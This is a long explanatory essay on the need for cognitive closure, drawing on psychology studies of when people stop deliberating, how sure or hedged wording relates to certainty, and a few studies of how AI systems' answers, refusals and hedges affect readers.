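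People tend to be more confident than accurate. *Dealing with Uncertain Situations*, Alquist and Baumeister's review of how people respond to uncertainty, describes a 1990 study in which people predicted what they would do over the coming months. They were 82.3% confident on average and right 68.2% of the time. The study did not concern the need for closure, and people can be overconfident about themselves without being in a hurry to decide.

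### Four questions to ask, and what each can miss

One test is whether the person would have continued if continuing were easier. If the buyer with the expensive medicine would have called an insurer that answered at once, then she stopped because of the wait, not the evidence. But people who stop for good reasons would also continue if it were easier. A buyer who rightly stops after one clue when clues cost 8 should gather more when they cost 4. We therefore have to compare the obstacle with the stakes.

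A "no" does not rule out defensive termination either, because people also stop when they like the answer. In *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot, 2019), 84 people watched televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt and judged whether they were in a factory that made mostly televisions or one that made mostly telephones. They could watch for as long as they liked, and they earned a reward for accurate answers. Each person had also "invested" in one kind of factory, gaining points if they were in it and losing points if they were in the other, whatever they answered.

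Wishful answers earned nothing, yet players stopped sooner, and on weaker evidence, when they concluded that they were in the factory they had invested in. They mistook a bad factory for a good one 31% of the time and a good one for a bad one 25% of the time. Gesiarz and colleagues found the same pattern in a second sample of 92 people. Watching was already easy, so making it easier would probably not have helped. These players wanted a specific answer rather than just any answer.

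*Does new evidence reopen the question?* Someone who has stopped only for now should reconsider when a relevant fact turns up, though one fact should not always make much difference. A buyer with a lead of four who finds one contrary clue should become 93% sure instead of 97%, and should keep the same policy. A change of mind does not prove that someone is open-minded, either. Mock jurors moved furthest towards their partner's view when they were in a noisy room and had no legal analysis, apparently because they wanted a verdict and their partner offered one.

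It also matters who picks the new evidence. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* (2022), people chose between two visible options and could then look again before revising their choice. They looked more at the option they had chosen, particularly when they were confident, and were more likely to stick with it even when it was wrong. The effect disappeared when the experimenters decided what people saw. A buyer who rereads the documents alone may therefore become more convinced for no good reason, so it is better to have someone else choose which pages to reread.

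*Can the person name what would change their mind?* "I'd switch if the cheap one doesn't cover my medicine" is a good answer, because the person can look that up. A bad answer names evidence the person will never get. Yudkowsky suggests considering how hard the evidence is to get. He would suspect someone who has reached a comfortable conclusion without examining plenty of evidence that is quick and easy to get, or someone who dislikes where the evidence is heading and asks for hard-to-get evidence that nobody can supply soon.

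This question is unfair to people whose knowledge is hard to put into words. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse but be unable to say what would change her mind. Asking can also change the person's state of mind. In a 2013 study that Alquist and Baumeister describe, people held less extreme views on a policy after explaining step by step how it would work, apparently because they had become less sure of those views. Someone who names three possible objections when asked may not have considered any of them before.

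One test is whether the next step can change the answer. Much research that feels diligent can't change it. Alquist and Baumeister describe a card gamble after which most players were willing to pay to learn where the winning card they had not chosen had been, although knowing could not change the outcome. Most people asked to advise someone in that position recommended not paying. People seem to be better at judging whether information is useful when someone else wants it.

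If people apply this question too literally, though, they will stop when they ought to continue. For the buyer whose leading policy is one clue ahead, the next clue will either confirm that policy or produce a tie, in which case the buyer can only guess. If the buyer plans to stop after that clue regardless of the result, the chance of being right is 0.58 × 84.5% + 0.42 × 50%, or 70%, the same as before, so the extra clue is worth nothing. But a plan to continue until one policy is two clues ahead raises the chance to 84%. The question should therefore be about the whole plan rather than the next clue.

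### Ending the work without an answer

In everyday speech, closing a question means answering it, but people can also stop working on a question without answering it. The buyer can let the old policy renew, put off the choice until next month, or reject both new policies. Berens and Funke (2020) examined the last two in *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral*.

In one study, 312 German students and doctoral candidates each considered one of four situations, such as choosing between two student flats or two internships. Each person read eight versions of it, in which the options were attractive or unattractive, a detail was known or missing, and the deadline was near or far. For each version, the person could take either option, decide later, or refuse both.

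Deferring a decision and refusing both options had different causes. People deferred 24% of decisions when they had plenty of time, but only 2% when the deadline was close. They refused both options 36% of the time when the options were unattractive and 1% when they were attractive. When both options were attractive and the deadline was distant, a missing detail raised deferral from 19% to 28%, as one would expect if people were waiting to learn that detail.

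Scores on a short need for closure questionnaire did not predict either kind of avoidance, deferral (*r* = .06) or refusal (*r* = −.02). Berens and Funke had expected people high in the need to defer less, and they suspect that the questionnaire mixes traits with opposite effects. Another possible reason is that people high in the need found the decisions somewhat harder (*r* = .17), and people tended to defer decisions they found hard. Wanting an answer could make someone less likely to defer while the difficulty makes them more likely to, and the two effects could cancel out.

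After each decision, people rated their satisfaction with it from 0 to 100. Ratings averaged 70 after choosing, 73 after refusing both options and 55 after deferring. When both options were unattractive, the averages were 59 for choosing, 74 for refusing and 54 for deferring. Berens and Funke take this as a first hint that refusal is the healthier response, since a person who turns down two bad flats has at least reached a decision.

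But people rated only the response they had picked, so the averages compare different people in different situations. They also didn't have to live with the outcome. A student who means to ring the landlord tomorrow could choose "I will decide at a later time", but so could one who means to stop thinking about flats. The study shows that people can leave a choice without making it, but not which of those who deferred were being productive.

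Refusing both flats also settles whether the student will take either one, but leaves open where they will live. Whether that counts as stopping depends on which question is meant, so an observer who calls a decision "closed" should say which.

Some people stop searching to avoid learning the answer. Alquist and Baumeister cite studies by Howell and Shepperd in which people avoided medical results that might commit them to long and unpleasant treatment. When the researchers had them think through the consequences of knowing, fewer avoided the results, but only if the disease was easily treatable. About half still preferred not to know about a dangerous disease with no treatment. Stopping may even be justified in that case, since the result could not lead to a cure. Refusing a result that could lead to treatment is much closer to defensive termination, even though the person ends up without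 an answer.

### Open questions that affect other decisions

A person may also want closure on one matter and look for it in another. In *Can't finish what you started*, Kupor, Reich and Shiv (2015) showed people a video of a comedian telling a story. For some viewers, the video broke down just before the punch line. In what seemed to be a separate study, everyone then imagined shopping for five kinds of product, saw two items of each kind, and said whether they would buy one or keep looking.

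In the first study, viewers who missed the punch line chose to buy in an average of 2.50 of the five cases, compared with 1.48 for those who saw the whole clip. When the video broke down at a duller moment several seconds earlier, the average was 1.79, which was not reliably different from the average without an interruption. In the last study, people looked through real chocolates one at a time, believing they would receive the one they picked. Those who had missed the punch line looked at an average of 4.7 of the fourteen chocolates before choosing, and the others looked at 7.0.

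Kupor and colleagues also tested whether the interrupted viewers merely wanted a distraction. In this version, people could either read more about the products or return to the search later, so reading offered a distraction without a decision. Missing the punch line did not change how many people chose to read.

If the effect is real, asking whether someone would have continued if continuing were easier can point to the wrong cause. A buyer who signs abruptly after an upsetting, unfinished phone call may not have found the policies difficult.

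The evidence is fragile, however. The four studies excluded 143 of 501 participants for failing to meet the inclusion criteria, and one of the main comparisons had a *p*-value of .053. Participants reported whether the clip felt like "unfinished business", which sounds more like wanting to hear a particular joke than wanting any definite answer. Kupor and colleagues also could not show that choosing a chocolate relieved the feeling. The difference between the two groups vanished after the choice, but the change was not statistically reliable. Stopping after five chocolates is hardly an error, so the studies do not show that stopping earlier led to a worse decision.

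We would expect people with a high need for closure to be the most bothered when someone declines to answer them. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with 599 American adults, who each rated an AI system's responses to 18 general-knowledge questions. The researchers prepared the responses in advance. Some were true, some were false, and for most participants two or four were refusals, with or without a short reason.

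People rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and true answers scored highest, followed by false answers and then refusals. They were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. The need for closure did not affect how much they preferred an answer to a refusal. The gap was 1.96 points among people low in the need and 1.93 among people high in it. But unexplained refusals averaged about 1.2, near the bottom of the scale, so people high in the need had almost no room to show a stronger dislike.

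The need for closure did matter when people rated the system as a whole. Those high in it rated a system that never refused 0.41 points above systems that did, while other people showed no reliable difference. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points among people low in the need. This gap appeared whether or not the system had refused anything, so frustration over refusals does not explain it.

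These results fit the idea that people who want closure accept answers less critically, but they are correlations with a six-item questionnaire, and one of the items is about enjoying a routine. The participants had not asked the questions themselves and had no stake in the answers. Nahar and colleagues therefore measured whether people like being left without an answer. A person who dislikes a refusal might respond by looking the answer up, which would be productive.

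### What people gain and lose by staying unsure

Alquist and Baumeister distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, and the difference affects whether it is worth staying open. In subjective uncertainty, the fact exists but the person does not know it. In objective uncertainty, the matter is not yet decided. An insurance buyer can read the contract to find out whether a policy covers a medicine, but no amount of reading will tell them whether they will fall ill next year. Checking the coverage before choosing is reasonable, but a buyer who won't choose until they also know whether they will fall ill would search indefinitely.

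Recognizing uncertainty has practical benefits. People who think an accident or infection could happen to them are more likely to wear a seatbelt or wash their hands. Uncertainty also holds attention. In one experiment, people learned which of two pictures of rocks was more likely to come before an electric shock. Those whose arousal most closely tracked the actual uncertainty made the best predictions.

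Uncertainty can be pleasant. People who watched a shortened film and heard several possible accounts of what happened to its hero stayed in a good mood longer than people who learned which account was true. When the researchers described the two conditions to another group, 91% said they would rather know. If people generally misjudge this, they may sometimes rush to end uncertainty that would not have bothered them much. But viewers have very little at stake in a film. Among adolescents with cancer, those who felt more uncertain also reported more distress (*r* = .55), although those with the worst outlook may have had more uncertainty and more distress.

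Not knowing can also leave people with less effort for other tasks. In one study, some participants knew they would have to give a speech, some knew they would only listen, and some heard that the decision had been made but that the experimenter had left the list elsewhere. The last group did worst at a game that requires a steady hand, worse even than those who knew they would give the speech. In another study, some people scratched off a lottery ticket immediately, while others had to wait twenty minutes. Those who had to wait gave up sooner on arithmetic problems afterwards, though almost nobody had won.

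Alquist and Baumeister suggest that uncertainty prompts people to save their energy. Much of this work grew out of Baumeister's theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control draws on a limited supply of energy. Large replication projects have since found little or no depletion effect, so the claim that uncertainty reduces effort is less certain than their review implies.

Searching too eagerly can also lead people to accept bad answers. Alquist and Baumeister describe research on people whose curiosity comes mainly from a wish to get rid of uncertainty. These people were more likely than others to claim to recognise made-up concepts, find meaning in nonsense and believe false information. Keeping a question open helps only if the person is also prepared to reject bad answers, and someone who badly wants the uncertainty to end may not be.

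### When fear of error becomes defensive

The motives that keep people thinking can also go wrong. Strojny and colleagues note that some of the first motivation research in this field studied the fear of being wrong, which changes how people collect and analyse information. Like accountability, this fear can make people search for longer.

More caution does not guarantee better answers. In the digit experiments, fear of looking unskilled did not make students more accurate. Berens and Funke mention research on emergencies in which repeated deliberation about what might go wrong led to inaction and worse outcomes. In their own study, people who described themselves as anxious about decisions did not reliably defer more, while self-described habitual postponers deferred slightly more (*r* = .21).

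The length of a delay may matter less than whether it responds to the circumstances. Berens and Funke cite a 2007 study by Patalano and Wengrovitz, in which indecisive people adjusted less than others to the risk of waiting, though they did not always defer more. A person using uncertainty productively should wait longer when waiting is safe and informative than when it isn't. Someone who waits about as long in both cases is probably protecting themselves from the decision.

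Fear of error is reasonable to the extent that an error would be harmful. In the example of the two policies, suppose that clues cost 4 each and the buyer already has a lead of three. Going on to a lead of four would add about 4 points to the value of the choice and cost about 12, so the buyer should stop. Because the benefit grows in proportion to the difference between a right and a wrong choice, the extra clues would be worth buying only if that difference were at least about 292, nearly three times what it is. If the wrong policy would leave the buyer unable to pay for an operation, the difference could easily be that large. A buyer who keeps reading can check whether the fear is reasonable by asking whether a mistake would be nearly three times as bad as they first thought.

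Accountability complicates this, because the person who decides may not bear all the consequences. A manager who picks the wrong insurer for a company's staff will get the blame, but if she commissions a third consultant's report after the first two have agreed, the company pays for it and the staff wait. The third report is therefore worthwhile to her, even though it is not worthwhile when everyone affected is considered. She may sincerely believe she is being careful, and it would help to ask whether she would still want the third report if nobody would ever know she had read it.

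## Why sure wording can mislead about certainty

An observer usually can't see why someone stopped thinking about a question, but can hear how they talk about it. The argument's fourth premise is that sure wording may reflect a wish to stop. If so, an insurance buyer who says "it's definitely the cheap one" may sound sure more because she is tired than because of what she knows about the policies.

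### Four kinds of closure marker

Closure markers are words and phrases that present a question as settled. They do this in several ways, some of which involve no claim of certainty.

| Kind of marker | Examples | What the speaker does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | "definitely", "clearly", "without question" | States a claim with extra certainty |
| Factive verb | "we know that", "you realise that" | Takes the claim for granted |
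| Concluding connective | "therefore", "so", "taken together" | Presents the claim as following from earlier ones |
| Discussion-ending move | "so that's that", "let's just go with it" | Proposes to stop |

A booster, such as "certainly", makes a claim sound more certain without adding a reason to believe it. Factive verbs, such as "know", can do this less conspicuously. Someone who says "Dana knows that the policy excludes dental care" takes the exclusion for granted, as does someone who says "Dana doesn't know that the policy excludes dental care". A listener who doubts the exclusion has to interrupt to say so. "Think" and "believe" aren't factive, since Dana can believe something false. However, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models express doubt, lists both as factive.

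Words that introduce a conclusion are easier to check. When a buyer says "therefore we should take the cheap one", a listener can look back for the reasons and may find none.

People can try to end a discussion without sounding sure. Someone who says "I honestly have no idea, let's just go with it" admits to being unsure, but expresses a wish to stop more plainly than any booster could. People can also sound sure without wanting to end the discussion.

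### Evidence, confidence and the wish to stop

Suppose Maya and her husband Tom are comparing the two policies. Tom asks, "Does the cheap one cover your medicine?" Maya says, "It definitely does, so that's that."

Maya may have found the medicine in the insurer's list of covered drugs, in which case "definitely" expresses the strength of her evidence. Or she may not have looked, but feel confident because her sister once had a policy from the same insurer and never had trouble with prescriptions. "Definitely" then expresses that feeling, which may be stronger than her sister's experience justifies. Or she may have no idea, and say "definitely" because it is eleven at night and she wants Tom to stop asking.

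Tom could find out more by asking which page lists the medicine. Maya can answer that only if she has read the page. He could also offer to bet her $500 that the policy doesn't cover the medicine. She should be happy to accept if she feels sure, whether because of the list or because of her sister, but not if she only wants to go to bed.

The bet has a weakness, because wanting to stop can itself make people feel sure, as it may have done with the mock jurors who heard the printer. If tiredness affects Maya the same way, she will sincerely say "definitely" and take the bet.

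People who want closure may use sure wording for two reasons. They may have become more confident and be reporting that honestly, as Kruglanski's theory predicts. Or they may be trying to end a conversation by sounding surer than they feel. The theory explains much less about this second possibility, which depends on how people expect their listeners to react to sure wording.

### What the 1997 experiments found

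Two sets of experiments from 1997 tested whether the need for closure affects how people talk. They measured how abstract people's wording was, but did not count boosters or discussion-ending moves. In this research, a description is more abstract the further it moves from what someone visibly did towards what they are like. "Bruce punched Jacko" is concrete. *Communication goals and language abstraction* illustrates three more abstract levels with "Bruce hurts Jacko", which interprets the action, "Bruce hates Jacko", which describes a state of mind, and "Bruce is aggressive", which describes his character.

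Kruglanski expects people with a high need for closure to prefer abstract wording because of the permanence tendency, the desire for knowledge that lasts. For example, they might call someone who threw a punch aggressive, since a character trait should still hold next week.

Webster, Kruglanski and Pattison (1997), in *Motivated language-use in intergroup contexts*, tested this by asking people to describe the actions of someone on their own side or the other side of the American abortion debate. Participants, who believed the study was about how people form impressions, learned that the person had lent money to a friend in need and had persuaded a friend to cheat. They then described both acts in their own words. The table compares the descriptions by participants with a high need for closure and those with a low need.

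| Whose behaviour | Lending money | Persuading a friend to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on the participant's side | More abstract | No reliable difference |
| Someone on the other side | No reliable difference | More abstract |

In the first experiment, the researchers measured participants' need for closure with the questionnaire. In the second, they raised it with a noisy printer, checked that it had changed, and found the same pattern.

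Kruglanski explains the pattern with two effects of the need for closure. It makes people favour abstract wording, and it makes them favour their own group, whose shared opinions give them a stable view of the world. Both effects encourage people to call an ally "generous" and an opponent "dishonest". When an ally cheats, though, the two effects cancel out, because loyalty leads people to describe the act concretely, as a single lapse.

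This is better evidence for a motive than most results from noise experiments, because if the printer had only made it harder to think, people might have used short labels such as "generous" and "dishonest" for everyone. However, Kruglanski points out that people can also favour their group for other reasons, such as its prestige, and that a strong enough wish to do so could bias their wording in the same way. An abstract description of an opponent may therefore come from hostility rather than a general wish for an answer.

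Rubini and Kruglanski (1997), in *Brief encounters ending in estrangement*, studied how the wording of a question affects the answer. "Why do you own a dog?" is about something a person does, and tends to produce an answer about that person, such as "because I enjoy the companionship". The more abstract question "Why do you like dogs?" tends to produce an answer about dogs, such as "because dogs are good companions".

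In the first experiment, people ranked 32 questions on four topics by how likely they would be to use them in an interview. Those who worked in noise gave higher ranks to the more abstract questions. In the second, people with a high need for closure chose questions that drew more abstract answers, and the people who answered abstract questions felt less friendly towards the interviewer. The same chain of effects appeared in free conversation in the third experiment. Kruglanski suggests that people reveal less of themselves when they answer an abstract question, and so feel more distant from the person asking.

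### How far abstract wording is from sure wording

Abstract wording is a poor substitute for closure markers, because a statement can be abstract and unsure ("Maybe she's dishonest") or concrete and sure ("She definitely took $20 from the till on Monday"). Abstractness is an even poorer substitute in the questions that Rubini and Kruglanski studied, because a question doesn't present anything as settled, however abstract it is.

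The two kinds of wording could still have a common cause. A person who wants a lasting answer might both make a claim about character and add a booster to protect it. The 1997 experiments make this more plausible because they show that the need for closure can affect word choice, though they don't show that it leads people to use boosters such as "definitely".

Another experiment from the same year suggests a different way that a need for closure can lead to words like "obviously". In a study Kruglanski describes in his book, he and Richter asked students to write descriptions of 30 abstract figures, either for themselves or for someone else. Three to five weeks later, the students tried to match their own and other students' descriptions to the figures. Students with a low need for closure wrote more than twice as many words for someone else as for themselves. Students with a high need adjusted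 much less. They also used more figurative language, and readers matched fewer of their descriptions correctly.

In Kruglanski's explanation, people start from what they know and have to work to imagine what a listener doesn't. Someone who skips that work might call a point obvious because it is obvious to them. When Maya says "obviously it's covered," Tom may think she is claiming strong evidence, when she has only forgotten that he hasn't seen the list. The experiment counted words and figures of speech, so applying the explanation to boosters such as "obviously" is a guess, though researchers could easily check it.

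Research on dogmatism has come closer to counting closure markers. *Identifying Dogmatism in Social Media* (2016) describes a word list that Ertel published in 1985 to detect dogmatism through ideas such as certainty and compromise. It also describes later work that used the list to relate dogmatism to the quality of arguments in student essays. The paper uses a wider set of linguistic categories to identify dogmatism in text and applies the method to Reddit users. It mentions research in which dogmatic people spent less time framing a problem and expressed more certainty in their solution.

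The fourth premise predicts that combination. But dogmatism is a lasting trait, and a dogmatic person may argue at length without wanting to stop. To test the premise, researchers would have to change people's wish for closure and then count the markers in what they say next.

They could reuse a design that Kruglanski describes from a 1999 study he published with De Grada, Mannetti and Pierro. Twenty-four groups of four Italian students played managers who had to divide a cash prize among four workers. After half an hour, the researchers put half the groups under time pressure. Those groups talked for another 20 minutes on average, compared with 36 for the rest, and spent more of their talk on the task and less on friendly remarks.

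The researchers sorted the recorded remarks into questions and answers about the task, and positive or negative social remarks. Someone could code recordings like these for phrases such as "definitely", "we all know that" and "let's just vote", and should also ask the students privately how sure they were at those moments. If the phrases became more frequent while private confidence stayed the same, the students would be using sure wording to end the discussion. If both rose, the students might simply be saying how sure they felt.

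### Other reasons to sound sure or unsure

People also choose their words to suit the listener. In a 1992 experiment by Boudreau, Baron and Oliver, participants used more general character labels when describing someone to a listener who knew less than they did than to one who knew more. Kruglanski attributes this to the need for closure, assuming that an expert listener makes people worry about being wrong. But people may also simplify for a novice, or avoid sounding presumptuous in front of an expert, without wanting closure any more or less.

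A speaker's goals alone can change their wording. *Effects of communication goals and expectancies on language abstraction* (2003) reports five studies in which the aim of making someone look good or bad strongly affected how abstractly people described that person. Speakers can thus express beliefs they do not hold. If they can do this through abstract wording, which listeners rarely notice, they can also do it through words that express certainty, such as "definitely".

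Ulmer and colleagues review the main social reasons why speakers' wording may not match their certainty. Speakers use boosters to persuade and hedges to be polite. They hedge more when they talk to someone of higher rank, such as a manager, a teacher or a parent, and when a mistake could have serious consequences, as with a bad financial decision. They also consider how much blame they are willing to accept. "I'm sure the deadline is tomorrow" commits the speaker more than "I think the deadline is tomorrow", and damages their reputation more if the deadline was today.

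A person with weaker evidence can sound more certain than a person with stronger evidence. An insurance salesman paid on commission may say that a policy is "definitely" the right one after hearing almost nothing about the customer. A junior analyst who has read every page may tell the head of the company that the policy "might possibly" have a gap. The analyst has better evidence and may well feel surer, but her rank and the consequences of being wrong both lead her to hedge.

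Sure wording is even harder to interpret because people differ in how readily they use it. If a colleague says "definitely" about the weather, lunch and the football results, a listener learns very little when he says it about an insurance policy. The word is more informative from someone who normally says "I suppose", though she may be using it either because she found strong evidence or because she is losing patience.

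### How listeners respond

Even a sincere speaker can mislead, because listeners have to guess how much certainty a word expresses. In research that Ulmer and colleagues review, speakers and listeners used "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also took "possible" to mean a higher probability when the condition was deafness than when it was insomnia, although the two were equally common. Listeners may assume that speakers soften bad news.

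Stating certainty as a number helps only partly. A buyer who says "I'm 70% sure" gives the listener something to check, but people tend to round such figures and may use them to express a loose impression. People also generally prefer to express their own certainty in words but to hear other people's in numbers.

According to studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite, confident speakers seem persuasive until they turn out to be wrong, and then lose credibility, while people who hedged keep more of their listeners' trust. But confident speakers lose credibility only if someone finds out they were wrong. Tom will learn whether the policy covers Maya's medicine when they next fill a prescription, but he may never learn whether the other policy would have been cheaper over ten years. On questions like the second, a speaker can be overconfident for a long time without losing credibility.

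Listeners may also accept sure wording because they want an answer. Nahar and colleagues note that even a wrong answer can give a feeling of closure if it is definite.

Hedges can make people more careful. In an early experiment on AI answers, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. An impersonal hedge, "it's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

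Such hedges are useful only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Ulmer and colleagues later examined five commercial language models and found that in some cases the models' sure and unsure wording matched the correctness of their answers perfectly. In others, the models hedged more often on right answers than on wrong ones, so a reader who trusted the sure answers and doubted the hedged ones would have done worse than one who ignored the wording.

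Hedging also affects how people see an argument between others. Donkers and Ziegler (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Differ in Processing Uncertainty in Polarized Discourse*, had 122 people rate AI-written social media posts about universal basic income. People who saw more uncertainty in the posts saw less polarization, even when the posts varied in how emotional they were. The researchers suggest that signs of uncertainty prompt people to evaluate a message more carefully.

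This conclusion comes from a statistical model of how the ratings relate to one another, so it does not show that adding "I could be wrong" to an angry post would make readers think it moderate. Donkers and Ziegler also asked language models to rate the same posts, after adjusting each model to imitate one participant's rating habits. The models could tell polarized posts from moderate ones, but exaggerated the difference more than sixfold in the most extreme cases. Their ratings of uncertainty did not affect their ratings of polarization. A language model's prediction of how a hedge will affect human readers may therefore be wrong.

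### Premature closure in essays by people and language models

Whether an essay closes a question too soon depends on its argument as well as its wording. Bakhshi's study *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) distinguishes two ways to reach a conclusion. In *synthetic closure*, the writer combines competing considerations into one claim, often with "therefore" or "taken together". In *premature closure*, the writer declares the matter resolved before the argument justifies it, often with "it is clear that" or "obviously".

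For example, an essay on the two insurance policies would reach synthetic closure if it compared the premiums, deductibles and excluded treatments and concluded that, together, they favour the cheap one. It would close prematurely if it mentioned the exclusions, admitted that they are complicated, and went straight on to "it is clear that the cheap one is better".

Bakhshi compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by other human writers and 75 by language models from four companies. The human essays predate ChatGPT's release. He gave the models a question from each expert essay and asked for about 1,500 words that took a clear position, acknowledged a counterargument and engaged honestly with uncertainty.

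He also counted two kinds of expression in every essay. *Genuine* markers tie a claim to evidence or to a degree of confidence, as in "judging by the biopsy results" or "probably". *Performed* hesitancy only sounds thoughtful, as when a writer calls a relationship "deeply nuanced" without saying what is unclear. The first two rows of the table give the share of essays with each type of ending, and the next two give markers per 100 sentences.

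| | Experts | Other people | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic closure | 66.7% | 69.3% | 76.0% |
| Question left open | 2.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% |
| Genuine markers | 28.3 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Performed hesitancy | 5.7 | 5.8 | 11.4 |
| Form-meaning divergence | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 |

The rates of synthetic closure and premature closure did not differ reliably between the groups. But the models left the question open more often, in eighteen essays compared with the experts' two. Bakhshi suspects that the models have learned to end essays with phrases such as "remains an open question". That is possible, but he had also told the models to engage with uncertainty, and the human writers received no such instruction.

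The main comparison is *form-meaning divergence*, which is meant to capture how far an essay's rhetoric goes beyond its evidence:

divergence = (rhetorical devices × performed hesitancy) / (genuine markers + 1)

The divergence score combines the rates per sentence of rhetorical devices, performed hesitancy and genuine markers. The devices include rhetorical questions and groups of three parallel phrases. An essay of 100 sentences with 30 devices, 10 cases of performed hesitancy and 25 genuine markers would have a divergence of (0.30 × 0.10) / 1.25, or 0.024. The language models' essays scored reliably higher than those of both human groups.

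If the writer replaces all ten cases of performed hesitancy with "obviously", the formula gives the essay a score of zero, even though it now sounds much surer on the same evidence. Bakhshi's example of overclaiming, a sentence that begins "Without question, sleep deprivation impairs attention", would also score zero because it has no performed hesitancy. The formula therefore detects ornate writing only when it contains empty hedges.

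His sorting of the markers has a similar problem. He counts "clearly" and "certainly" as genuine markers because they express a degree of confidence, but treats "it is clear that" as a typical sign of premature closure. So the same claim to certainty can count for a writer in one part of the analysis and against them in another.

Bakhshi used a language model to sort the essays' sentences and assess how the essays ended, but he did not fully check its reliability against human readers. The incomplete check matters most for premature closure, because identifying it requires deciding whether the argument supports the conclusion. He also did not check whether any of the essays' claims were true, so the study can't show whether the writers were well calibrated.

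Even a reliable finding of premature closure in a model's essay would not be evidence that the model felt a need for closure. Ulmer and colleagues attribute how language models express certainty to their training data, the conversation so far and the training that makes them helpful. In Bakhshi's study, the models wrote conclusions because he asked for a clear position in 1,500 words.

Sure wording can still mislead a reader. Ulmer and colleagues describe a test from March 2025 in which journalists asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Readers had good reason to distrust its sure tone, even without assuming that the tone came from a need for closure.

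### What a closure marker is worth as evidence

When speakers use a closure marker, they present a question as settled. The more often they would use the marker without wanting to stop deliberating, the weaker the evidence it gives that they want to stop.

Suppose Tom thinks there is a 20% chance that Maya is only trying to end the conversation. From long experience, he knows that she says "definitely" 60% of the time when she is trying to end one and 40% of the time when she isn't. After hearing the word, he should raise his estimate to

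(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.40) = 0.12 / 0.44, or about 27%.

Maya's sure word is only weak evidence that she wants to stop. Suppose he then slides the list of covered drugs across the table and she pushes it away unread. If she would do that 60% of the time when she wants to stop and 10% of the time otherwise, his estimate that she wants to stop should rise from 27% to about 69%. This assumes that, given her motive, what she says doesn't affect whether she pushes the list away. Refusing an easy check is much stronger evidence than a sure word because people who don't mind continuing rarely refuse one.

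These figures are invented, and no study described here has measured the real ones. Tom can estimate them because he knows how Maya usually talks and can see how late it is. A stranger who reads "definitely" in an email has to find out whether the writer always talks like that, what the writer wants from the recipient, and what evidence the writer had.

If the stranger can get the evidence, the writer's motive matters much less. Maya may have said "so that's that" only because she wanted to go to bed, but if the medicine is on the list, the policy covers it.

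## What exploratory language shows about deliberation

Suppose Maya had told Tom, "It might not cover my medicine." According to the argument's fifth premise, wording like this may reflect continued thought, and she could be weighing a real possibility. But she could also be trying not to sound bossy, or she may not have read a single page and so can't honestly say anything more definite.

### Hedges that do some work

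Exploratory language keeps alternatives under consideration by naming them, saying what they depend on, giving reasons, or asking questions whose answers could affect the choice. An empty hedge only makes the speaker sound less committed.

| What the speaker could do | Exploratory | Empty |
|---|---|---|
| Name an alternative | "The expensive policy might suit us better, because it has no limit on hospital stays" | "There might be other ways of looking at it" |
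| State a condition | "If we have another child, the lower deductible saves us money" | "It depends on a lot of things" |
| Give a reason | "Probably the cheap one, since we hardly ever see a doctor" | "Probably the cheap one, I suppose" |
| Ask a question that matters | "Does the deductible apply to each of us or to the whole family?" | "But who can really say?" |

An exploratory sentence gives Tom something to look up or argue with, while from an empty one he learns only that Maya is unsure or wants to seem unsure. Words like "might" don't distinguish the two, since they appear in both columns and the question about the deductible contains no hedge.

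### Children who learned to reason aloud

In *Children's Talk and the Development of Reasoning in the Classroom*, Mercer, Wegerif and Dawes (1999) tested whether teaching exploratory talk in British schools improves reasoning. They define exploratory talk as talk in which partners "engage critically but constructively with each other's ideas", giving reasons for their challenges and discussing alternatives before they decide. The researchers had rarely heard such talk in primary schools, where children mostly either contradicted one another or added to each other's ideas without questioning them.

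Sixty children aged nine and ten took nine lessons in exploratory talk over ten weeks. Each class agreed on its own rules, such as asking for reasons and being prepared to change their minds. Another 64 children in similar classes had their normal lessons. Before and after the ten weeks, all the children took Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of choosing the piece that completes an abstract pattern. They took one version in groups of three and another alone.

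Before the lessons, a boy in one group, Graham, kept insisting on answer 2 to a puzzle. He ignored Tess's good reason for a different answer, and Suzie circled 2 before saying that she disagreed. When the group tried the same puzzle after the lessons, Tess proposed 6 and Suzie proposed 1, which was correct. Graham stopped them, compared the pieces aloud, explained why 1 fitted and asked whether they agreed.

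The researchers counted three expressions in this group's talk about eight puzzles that it first got wrong and later got right. "Because" went from 6 uses to 26, "I think" from 1 to 24, and "agree" from 3 to 18. But all the wrong answers came before the lessons and all the right ones after, so the counts can't separate the effect of the talk from that of other changes, such as the children's familiarity with the puzzles.

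Combined uses of the three expressions rose from 120 to 410 in three recorded groups that took the lessons, and from 136 to 139 in three comparison groups. One group accounted for 235 of the 290 extra uses. The lessons had also taught some of this wording directly. One teacher handed out cards reminding the children to ask "What do you think?" and told them to follow it with "Why do you think that?", questions that children are likely to answer with "I think" and "because".

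The test scores are better evidence, because the children could not raise them by repeating phrases.

| Average score | With lessons, before | With lessons, after | Comparison, before | Comparison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In groups (out of 60) | 41.43 | 45.58 | 42.72 | 44.08 |
| Alone (out of 36) | 30.56 | 32.68 | 31.87 | 32.89 |

Children who took the lessons improved more than the comparison children in both versions. The difference was statistically significant for children working alone (*p* = .04) but not for groups (*p* = .06), although the lessons were about working in groups. Both *p*-values come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. In a two-tailed test, the result for children working alone would not be significant at the usual threshold. The children who took the lessons also started with lower scores and, when working alone, finished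 just below the comparison children.

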